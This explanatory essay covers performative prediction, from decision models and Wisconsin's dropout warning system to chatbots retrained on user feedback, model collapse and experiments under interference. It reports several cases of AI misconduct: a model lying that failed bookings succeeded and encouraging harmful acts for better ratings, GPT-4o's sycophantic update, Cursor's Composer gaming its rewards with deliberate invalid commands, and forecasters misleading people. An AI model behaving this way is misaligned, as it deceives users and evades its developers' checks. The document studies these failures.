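In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) show how predictions of the outcome under each action can serve several objectives at once. They assume that a decision about a person can change that person's outcome but not their features. The decision may itself be a prediction, such as a label.

Suppose a school labels a student either "likely to graduate" or "at risk". The student has a 60% chance of graduating after the first label and an 80% chance after the second, because the second brings extra tutoring. These two numbers are enough to choose the best label for different objectives:

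- If the school wants its labels to be right, it should choose "likely to graduate", which is right 60% of the time. "At risk" would be right only 20% of the time.
- If it wants the student to graduate, it should choose "at risk".
- If it also counts the cost of tutoring, it should choose "at risk" only when a 20-point better chance of graduating is worth that cost.

Kim and Perdomo use the term *performative omnipredictor* for a model that can be used to choose decisions under a whole list of losses. For each loss, the user treats the model's predictions as true and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss for each person. The resulting performative risk must be at most a small amount δ above that of the best rule in a chosen comparison set.

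An ordinary model may not show which help is best for each student. Suppose there are two types of student, each suited to a different type of help. Students graduate 70% of the time with the help that suits them and 30% with the other. A standard regression that adds the effect of the student's type to the effect of the help would estimate no average effect for either. It would predict a 50% chance of graduating for everyone and give no reason to prefer either type of help.

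Kim and Perdomo's algorithm detects such failures by searching for a decision rule whose real average loss differs from the model's prediction. It then corrects the model and repeats the search. In the example, it would detect that giving students the help that suits them works much better than the model predicts. The number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/δ². The finished model can be fairly simple even if people's reactions are very complicated, because it only has to predict the average losses of the rules under comparison and of the rules it recommends.

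The algorithm learns from randomly assigned decisions. One trial is enough to evaluate every rule being compared, so the school doesn't have to put each one into use. But some students who need tutoring won't get it during the trial.

The proofs cover only yes-or-no outcomes and exclude cases where people change their features to get a better prediction. They also assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own features and the decision about them, which rules out cases such as traffic, where drivers slow each other down. The guarantee covers only the losses on the original list, so it may not hold for an objective that nobody thought of before training.

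### Searching for the performative optimum

A designer who has chosen one loss can instead search for the performative optimum. The example of the coin that follows its forecast illustrates what information each search method requires. In that example, retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, while the optimum is 83.3%.

Miller and colleagues estimate the distribution map and then calculate the optimum. Their method depends on assuming the right kind of reaction. If the coin followed forecasts between 60% and 80% but ignored any increase above 80%, a straight line fitted to the lower forecasts would give the wrong optimum.

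Even when predictions strongly influence the outcome, the form of that influence sometimes makes the best model easy to find. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election margin, where both the forecast and its effect on the margin change linearly with the model's parameters. The forecast error is then linear too, so its average square is bowl-shaped however strongly voters react, and a developer can reach the lowest point by gradually adjusting the parameters.

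*Performative gradient descent*, which Izzo and colleagues proposed in 2021, adjusts the model in small steps that take its influence on the data into account. At a forecast of 75%, ordinary training finds nothing to improve. But the coin's chance of heads rises by 0.2 points for each point that the forecast rises, so the loss changes at a rate of

(1 − 2 × 0.75) × 0.2 = −0.1.

Raising the forecast by one percentage point lowers the loss by about 0.001. The developer has to estimate the forecast's influence from data. The proof that the method reaches the optimum also assumes that the performative risk is bowl-shaped. Zhao (2022) points out in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* that this assumption is hard to verify.

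Jagadeesan and colleagues developed a more cautious method, which tries out some models and uses the results to rule out others. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the chance of heads moves by at most 0.2 points for each point the forecast changes. The forecaster predicts 75%, collects many flips, and finds an average loss of 0.1875. On the same flips, a forecast of 50% would have a loss of 0.25. Switching to 50% could change the coin enough to lower that loss by at most 0.05, to 0.20, which is still worse than 0.1875, so the forecaster can rule out 50% without trying it.

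The same calculation rules out every forecast below 55% or above 95%. It doesn't rule out 83.3%, which has a loss of 0.194 on those flips but might have one as low as 0.178 in use, so the forecaster should try it.

This method works even when the performative risk isn't bowl-shaped. But Zhao notes that it has to explore the whole range of possible models, which is often impractical. Each trial also affects real people. A bank, for example, would have to charge some borrowers interest rates that turn out to be wrong.

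All these methods minimize whatever loss they are given. With squared error alone, they could lead the school in the earlier example to predict exactly 50% and let the student drop out. To avoid this, the designer has to add a term for people's welfare to the loss, much as a navigation app can count the delay each driver causes others. Ordinary retraining would ignore such a term.

### A forecaster trained for welfare

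Góis and colleagues trained a forecaster with welfare as its objective in their game about preventing a disaster. They simulated a network of 20 people, each in a group with their neighbours. In each of 20 rounds, the forecaster, a neural network, took in what everyone did in the last round and predicted what they would do next.

After each round, the simulated people update their trust by using Bayes' rule to compare the forecaster's predictions with their own expectation, which is that each neighbour will pay with a probability of 80%. Suppose a person has 50% trust in the forecaster, which gives one neighbour a 90% chance of paying. If the neighbour pays, trust rises to

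(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

If the neighbour doesn't pay, trust falls to 33%. A forecaster that keeps making false predictions therefore soon loses its influence.

Training the network to maximize the number of successful groups prevented the very low cooperation that training for accuracy usually produced, but it made the predictions less accurate. The researchers also trained it on both goals at once, with a threshold of 50%, and traced a *Pareto front*, the set of compromises where more of one goal means less of the other. A designer can use the curve to see how much accuracy is lost for each gain in cooperation, but still has to judge how much loss is acceptable.

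Training for welfare can also lead to strange strategies. In the example of three people in a row, the only forecast that can come true is that nobody pays. A forecaster that maximizes welfare has to mislead the middle person, and it must later regain the trust it loses. In some versions of the game, the best way to regain trust is to bring about the outcome people least expect and predict it correctly. For instance, if the forecaster gives a neighbour only a 10% chance of paying and the neighbour doesn't pay, trust rises from 50% to 82%. Maximizing the group's long-run welfare can therefore involve causing an occasional failure.

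The training also relied on knowing exactly how the simulated people make decisions, which no designer knows about real people. A graph neural network, a type of model designed for networks, couldn't promote cooperation on its own because it always gave the same prediction for two people in identical positions, even when only one of them had to pay. This flaw went unnoticed when the researchers trained for accuracy.

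### Mitigation or appraisal

Philosophers disagree about whether forecasters should aim for good outcomes. *Managing Performative Models* (Khosrowi, 2023) distinguishes two views. On the *mitigation* view, forecasters should include people's reactions in their models so that the published forecast is accurate. On the *appraisal* view, a model's influence can count in its favour if the effects are good. Khosrowi finds neither view fully convincing.

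The best argument for mitigation is that people need honest forecasts to make their own decisions. If epidemiologists expect a forecast to keep people at home, they can account for that reaction and publish the number of cases that will occur. Voters and politicians can then decide whether that number is acceptable.

Publishing a frightening worst case to make people stay at home would take this decision away from them. Winsberg and Harvard argued in 2022 that using models in this way is deceitful and threatens democracy, since reasonable people disagree about whether such restrictions do more good than harm. Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025) divides this objection into four charges: that the forecasters hide what they are doing, do a job that belongs to politicians, misrepresent the world, and may bring about a result that some people don't want.

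In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen apply a form of mitigation to tools that predict whether defendants will commit crimes. Ideally, such a tool would consider only causes of crime that don't depend on its own prediction. For example, if a high score leads to prison and prison makes a person more likely to reoffend, the tool shouldn't count that effect as part of the person's risk. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen would hold developers and users accountable for any harm caused by breaking this rule.

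The best argument for appraisal is that an inaccurate forecast may have had its intended effect. Many models overestimated the spread of COVID-19, partly because people reacted to the forecasts. In 2021, van Basshuysen and colleagues compared such models to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. We wouldn't call the doctor incompetent if the patient changed habits and survived.

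Accuracy also can't determine which forecast to make when several would come true, as in the bank example, so someone has to choose between them. Góis and colleagues argue that focusing only on accuracy is therefore not neutral.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues wanted to judge a model's influence only after the fact, and opposed "wishful modelling", or choosing a model for the effects it might have. Ortmann objects that scientists who expect a forecast to change behaviour can't simply pretend otherwise. Similarly, a doctor may warn a patient because the warning might change the patient's habits. *Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen, 2023) defends the stronger claim that influence can be a legitimate purpose of some models.

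The charge of manipulation is strongest when an advisor gives false forecasts. It is weaker when the advisor chooses among forecasts that would each come true if made, especially if it discloses how it chooses. It is weakest when the advisor predicts the result of each action, because a doctor who says "if you exercise, you will probably live longer" hides nothing and leaves the decision to the patient. However, Góis and colleagues warn that people may ignore a message with too many scenarios, and that the number of scenarios shown also affects what people do.

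Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) consider this a political decision that belongs to the people with a stake in the system, not to technicians. They would judge a system by whether its effects are better than those of current practice. Kim and Perdomo's method could make it easier to leave the choice of objective to those people, because an elected school board could compare objectives without retraining the model. But the board would still have to settle disagreements among parents, teachers and taxpayers.

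### Better predictions or better help in Wisconsin

An advisor can also have the right objective and still achieve little. Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to help schools raise graduation rates. Each year the system used more than 40 features to estimate every middle-school student's chance of graduating on time, and labelled the student's risk low, moderate or high.

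Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the predictions that Wisconsin's dropout early warning system made for about 215,000 students. The on-time graduation rate was 97% for students labeled low risk, 83% for those labeled moderate risk and below 70% for those labeled high risk. The AUC was 0.80. The system consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but students with higher scores graduated more often, and schools mainly needed to know whom to help first.

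The ranking was less reliable across racial groups. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students scored closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students with the same risk of not graduating. Better predictions could have corrected this.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of each cutoff. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised it by 2.2 points. The confidence intervals for both estimates include zero, so both increases may be due to chance.

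A randomized trial of similar systems was only slightly more encouraging. In 2014, the US Department of Education gave an early-warning system to about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were often absent, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. The schools also found the system hard to adopt.

More detailed predictions would probably not have made much difference in Wisconsin. Adding a student's own test scores, absences and other details to the characteristics of their school and district only slightly improved the researchers' ability to identify future dropouts. They calculate that directing help to whole schools would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using individual predictions, and at lower cost. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level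 predictions are also much easier to act on.

This calculation assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Individual predictions would matter more if, for instance, tutoring helped only students with a particular difficulty. The researchers also warn that the result depends on the large differences between Wisconsin's school districts and may not hold in a place like New York City.

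They conclude that the main difficulty was overcoming the barriers that keep at-risk students from well-resourced schools and neighbourhoods, rather than identifying those students. The evidence fits this view, although the comparison at the cutoffs can't show what a better-funded programme would have achieved. It measures only the effect of a label, which could bring tutoring in one school and nothing in another.

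The state advised schools to start with high-risk students. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Without those records, Wisconsin can't work out which kinds of help raised graduation rates, or predict how a student would do with and without each one.

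## Chatbots as advisors to many people at once

Wisconsin's system gave school staff one score per student, whereas a chatbot gives open-ended advice on almost any subject. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and it had one default personality for all of them.

A chatbot can influence people, and through them its successors, in several ways. Users rate its answers, and a developer may train the next version on the ratings. People pick up its wording and opinions, and later models learn from what those people write. Many people may also act on the same answer at once and interfere with each other. The evidence for these loops differs a great deal, so it helps to consider them separately.

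Here θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, and D(θ) covers the ratings, texts and actions that arise while people use it. A harmful stable point can arise only if the data depend on the model in use, the developer trains the next model on those data, and retraining has a resting point where people fare badly. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies this framework to "self-evolving" language models, whose updates change their own future training data, and treats stability as a meaningful target for them. But the convergence theorems described earlier don't cover training a chatbot to win approval, so such retraining may never settle.

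### Training on users' approval

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text (*pretraining*), then train it on example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). In *preference training*, people compare or rate answers, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Some developers also use ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. These reactions are a doubtful test of whether advice is good, because the conversation may have changed what the user believes.

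In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on such reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

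Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie well. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to leave out the dangers when users were unsure about trying something harmful, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.

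In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their backgrounds and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

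Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and chose how they would react. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and no user returned in a later round with changed opinions. The experiment shows what repeated training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how many real users give such ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

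According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which gives different users different versions, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and completed the release on 25 April. It added new instructions to the model on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

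The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for that approval. The hospital that judged its survival model by AUC made a similar mistake.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so it's unclear from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The episode also involved only one round of training, which OpenAI reversed within days, so it's not evidence of where repeated rounds would have led.

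### Live systems that learn from users' reactions

Meta published a more controlled test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained chatbots partly to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that Meta AI users can attach to an answer. They varied the weight of this goal alongside helpfulness and safety, then compared the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each model.

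| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% gain means roughly 1.28 hearts per thousand answers instead of 1. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

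Users often give a heart when they leave a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the highest weight therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every answer, even while the user was still talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Before this training, Han and colleagues had built a model that predicts hearts and checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The model's average score for a version correlated at 0.95 with how often real users gave that version hearts. This is close to a measured distribution map, but it covers only a single number and shows how people reacted to different answers, not whether the answers changed them.

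Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, regularly runs the whole cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%, and slightly more of the model's edits stayed in users' code.

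The Composer model also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Later it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

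Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because they complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for code, which soon fails if it is wrong. Complaints are a weaker safeguard for advice about a marriage or an illness, because the user may never learn what better advice would have achieved.

Data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, support this worry. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

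In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had visibly acted on the advice in ways that didn't fit their values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. But ratings were still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, which suggests that approval can reveal harm users notice but not that they have been misled.

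The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could cause this, but a change in who leaves ratings or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems could too. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

Experiments show more directly that a chatbot can change its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The 2025 preprint also reports that sycophancy increased users' trust, which gives developers a reason to keep it.

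### How far preference training is to blame

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones.

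Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. Training the new model in the same way would raise the rate to 76%, and a third round would raise it to 90%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% after one round, so a round of training does less harm to a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with.

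When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many corrections, even if corrections earn more on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted in that direction. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to prevent sycophancy from increasing.

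This mechanism doesn't require users to change. The raters in the calculation have the same bias in every round, so the calculation describes training on a flawed score, which is a simpler problem than performative prediction. For the loop to be performative, the chatbot's answers would also have to change what people reward next.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models were on average about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

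Those three families learned from prepared sets of preferences rather than live reactions from their own users, so the result shows that a model can become sycophantic without an approval loop. It doesn't rule out such a loop in systems like the one Meta tested. Sycophancy can also pass from one model to the next without any ratings, since OpenAI says existing models write some of the answers it uses for fine-tuning.

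Retraining on users' reactions is an established practice, and studies show that chatbots affect both ratings and people. None of these studies followed real users long enough to show that their changed views altered their later ratings and pushed the next model further in the same direction. Researchers have seen a model settle into harmful behavior only in simulation, where Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped improving.

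### Text that comes back as training data

Chatbots can also affect what they later learn by influencing what people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the same people. They call it *lock-in* when one set of beliefs has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

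In one mathematical model, a group of users and a chatbot estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the chatbot, which combines what all the users believe. The users don't realize that its answer already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group locks in to a false value if

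(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows in each round trip between the users and the chatbot. If it is above 1, the feedback grows exponentially and outweighs new measurements, so early errors become permanent. The feedback dies away when the factor is below 1, and everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, this lock-in of early errors occurs once both weights exceed 0.1.

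Lock-in is this easy because the chatbot is assumed to add up its users' confidence. If it took an average instead, giving each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the left side would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

They then simulated 100 people with a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" about four opinions from an internet debating forum. The authority, played by the same model, only summarized what the group believed. Opinions converged towards one extreme on all four topics. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and 100 copies of one model may agree more readily than 100 people would.

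#### A test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations on a site that offered access to ChatGPT's models for a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch, and measured diversity by the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if every pair needs the whole tree and 0.5 if every pair needs only a branch of 1,000, because 1,000 is the square root of a million.

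The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers could test three of the site's switches to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure the trend bent downward at all three. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

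A new version might reduce diversity by echoing earlier users, or by being better at certain tasks and so attracting more of the same requests. The test can't separate these explanations. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred, and they call their results early-stage evidence.

#### Changes in human language

Changes in vocabulary are easier to detect than changes in belief. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. This estimate doesn't show whether people write differently when they aren't using a model.

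Speech is better evidence that chatbots influence people's language. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of them may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot had helped write. Saying "delve" more often is also harmless in itself, so the finding is stronger evidence of influence than of harm.

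#### Model collapse and the value of old data

*Model collapse* is the decline in a model's quality when it learns from text that earlier models produced. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the phrase, in which case no later model can learn it.

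In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, and found that their quality fell. The decline was only minor when they kept 10% of the original human data in every round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that keeping all earlier data can stop the errors from growing without limit. The reason is clearest for a model that learns only one average, such as average sentence length. Let v be the variance of the error when the model learns this average from one batch of human text.

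1. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, every generation adds another error of the same size. After t generations the variance is t × v, which grows forever.
2. If the developer adds each new batch to all the old ones, the second batch is half of the data, the third is a third, and so on. An error in batch t moves the average by only 1/t as much and adds v/t² to the variance.
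3. The total is v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65v.

Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who throw away their human data. Keeping that data doesn't prevent lock-in, however. If a chatbot changes people's opinions or vocabulary, their new texts are still written by humans, so a filter for machine-written text wouldn't remove them. Text from before chatbots avoids this influence but gets out of date, much as a navigation app that averages its whole history falls behind when the roads change.

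Researchers have so far observed parts of this loop separately. Model-written text is common, and human speech has probably shifted. Harmful end states have appeared in mathematical models, simulations and deliberately extreme training runs. It remains a hypothesis that people's changed beliefs shape a new model, which then narrows their beliefs further.

### Many people following the same advice

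Giving many people the same advice can make the advice wrong, even without any retraining. If 200 people ask a chatbot for a quiet restaurant and it sends them all to one with 40 seats, the restaurant will be too crowded to be quiet. Choosing at random among five similar restaurants would send about 40 people to each.

People can also lose when the advice doesn't change what it describes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It proves that firms can all end up with worse employees after adopting the same hiring algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

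In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, two strong and one weak. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own reviewers rank the weak applicant first 20% of the time, second 50% and last 30%. An algorithm is more accurate, ranking the weak applicant first 5% of the time, second 55% and last 40%.

| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that a firm hires the weak applicant |
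|---|---|
| Neither firm | 28% each |
| One firm | 15.5% for that firm, 31.4% for the other |
| Both firms | 30% each |

Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, both do worse than before. This is similar to Braess's paradox, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

The loss comes from sharing mistakes. When both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose gets the next applicant on the same list, so one of them hires the weak applicant whenever that applicant is in the top two, which happens 60% of the time. With separate reviewers, the second firm makes its own assessment of the remaining applicants. The first firm hires the weak applicant 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm's reviewers prefer the weak applicant to the remaining strong one 45% of the time. One of the firms therefore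 hires the weak applicant 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56% of the time, or 28% for each firm.

A much more accurate algorithm would still help both firms. If it always ranked the weak applicant last, neither firm would make a bad hire. The danger is greatest when a shared system is only somewhat better than the separate judgments it replaces.

People who use different chatbots may still not get independent advice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

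In the most direct experiment on crowding, described earlier, AI agents all avoided the road that an advisory described as less crowded. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement of people who ask a chatbot about jobs, holidays or investments.

For route advice, there is good evidence that outcomes depend on what the advisor tells people, but for general chatbots this is only a reasonable guess. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is an equilibrium between firms and involves no retraining. A training loop could form if crowds' behavior produced data that the next model was trained on, though so far this is only a suggestion. For example, a restaurant that a chatbot recommends will get more visitors and so more reviews, and a model trained on those reviews may recommend it again.

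## Testing and monitoring an advisor in use

Some of the failures described so far looked like successes on the measure the developer was watching. OpenAI's A/B test favoured the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and the hospital's AUC rose as more patients died. A useful test has to compare how people fare with and without the advice. A developer can make part of this comparison before release, more of it in a trial, and the rest only after release.

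### Before release

Past data can show whether a model predicts well, both overall and for each group of people, and whether it beats a simple rule such as giving everyone the average risk. But they can't show whether using the model will help, because the same predictions can lead to different decisions.

In the radiotherapy example, 400 of 1,000 patients survived when the hospital treated those with the best predicted survival, and 475 would have survived if it had treated those with the worst. The model's score on past data was the same either way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that even a model that scores well on patients from other hospitals may not benefit patients, since its effect depends on how it changes treatment decisions.

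A developer can also simulate the release. For a navigation app, this means moving every simulated driver to the recommended route and recalculating the travel times. In the bridge example, the simulation would show trips rising from 65 minutes to 80. The simulation's results depend on assumptions about how people react, so the developer should try weak reactions, strong ones and sudden cutoffs. Even if none of these tests reveals a danger, there may still be one.

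The developer should not start a trial if the model predicts poorly for a group that will receive the advice, or if plausible reactions to the advice lead to serious harm in the simulation. The trial should also wait until someone can name the decision the advice should change and the outcome that should improve.

### Why an ordinary A/B test can mislead

An A/B test gives a new version to randomly chosen people and compares their results with everyone else's. This works if one person's version doesn't affect anyone else's results. If it does, which is called *interference*, the comparison can be badly wrong.

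Suppose nearly all of the 4,000 drivers in the bridge example use the shortcut, and the developer hides it from a few of them at random. Those few take about 85 minutes and everyone else takes about 80, so the developer concludes that the shortcut advice saves 5 minutes. But withdrawing the advice from everyone would cut the trip to 65 minutes.

The test gives a favourable result however many drivers have the app:

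| Drivers with the app | Saving found by the A/B test | True change in the average trip, compared with no app |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.8 minutes | 0.05 minutes shorter |
| 2,000 | 15 minutes | 2.5 minutes longer |
| 3,960 | 5.2 minutes | 14.7 minutes longer |

The test correctly measures what one driver gains from having the app while other drivers' access stays the same. But a developer deciding whether to release the app needs to know the effect of everyone having it compared with no one having it, which researchers call the *total treatment effect*.

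Interference can also make a good change look bad. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, studied Netflix, which had limited its video quality during the COVID-19 pandemic to relieve overloaded networks. They used two very similar connections between Netflix and an internet provider. For five days, they limited video quality in 95% of viewing sessions on one connection and 5% on the other, about 14 million sessions in all.

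On each connection, limited sessions downloaded about 5% more slowly than unlimited ones, so both A/B tests suggested that the limit made congestion worse. But limited sessions on the mostly limited connection were 12% faster than unlimited sessions on the other connection, which showed that the limit had eased congestion. The limit had freed capacity that all sessions on a connection shared, so comparing sessions on the same connection hid the benefit.

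Few developers can copy this design. Netflix had thousands of such connections, and only these two were suitable.

### Randomizing whole areas or clinics

A developer can reduce interference by giving the same version to people who might affect each other. This is called *cluster randomization*, and the clusters might be towns, clinics or groups of friends.

If a social network gives a new feature to half its users at random, the chance that all 20 friends of a particular user will get it is about one in a million. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) explains that cluster randomization, which assigns the feature to whole groups of connected users, gives people in the middle of a cluster conditions close to those of a full release. People with contacts in several clusters still see a mixture. If someone has contacts in five clusters, and each cluster has an even chance of getting the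 feature, all five will get it only one time in 32. Analysts can leave such people out, but they then have less data.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this interference on the rental site Airbnb. If a higher fee makes one home more expensive, guests may book a similar home in the comparison group instead. The comparison group then gains bookings that the treated group loses, which exaggerates the effect of the fee. The researchers grouped homes that people tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of the groups they assigned fees home by home, and in the rest they gave every home in a group the same fee. The published version attributes at least 20% of the effect found by the home-by-home test to interference.

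Cluster randomization requires a larger sample because people in the same cluster tend to have similar results. A standard formula divides the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 40 clinics with 100 patients each and a correlation of 0.05, this comes to 5.95, so the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. Using 80 clinics with 50 patients each would raise this to about 1,160.

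Holtz and colleagues had this problem in a second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts. They estimated that interference accounted for 54% of the effect found by the home-by-home test, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. They also note that most companies' testing software doesn't support cluster randomization.

### Switching the whole area back and forth

When everyone affected shares one road network, a developer can run a switchback experiment like the one Arora and Kreidieh describe, which covered ten cities.

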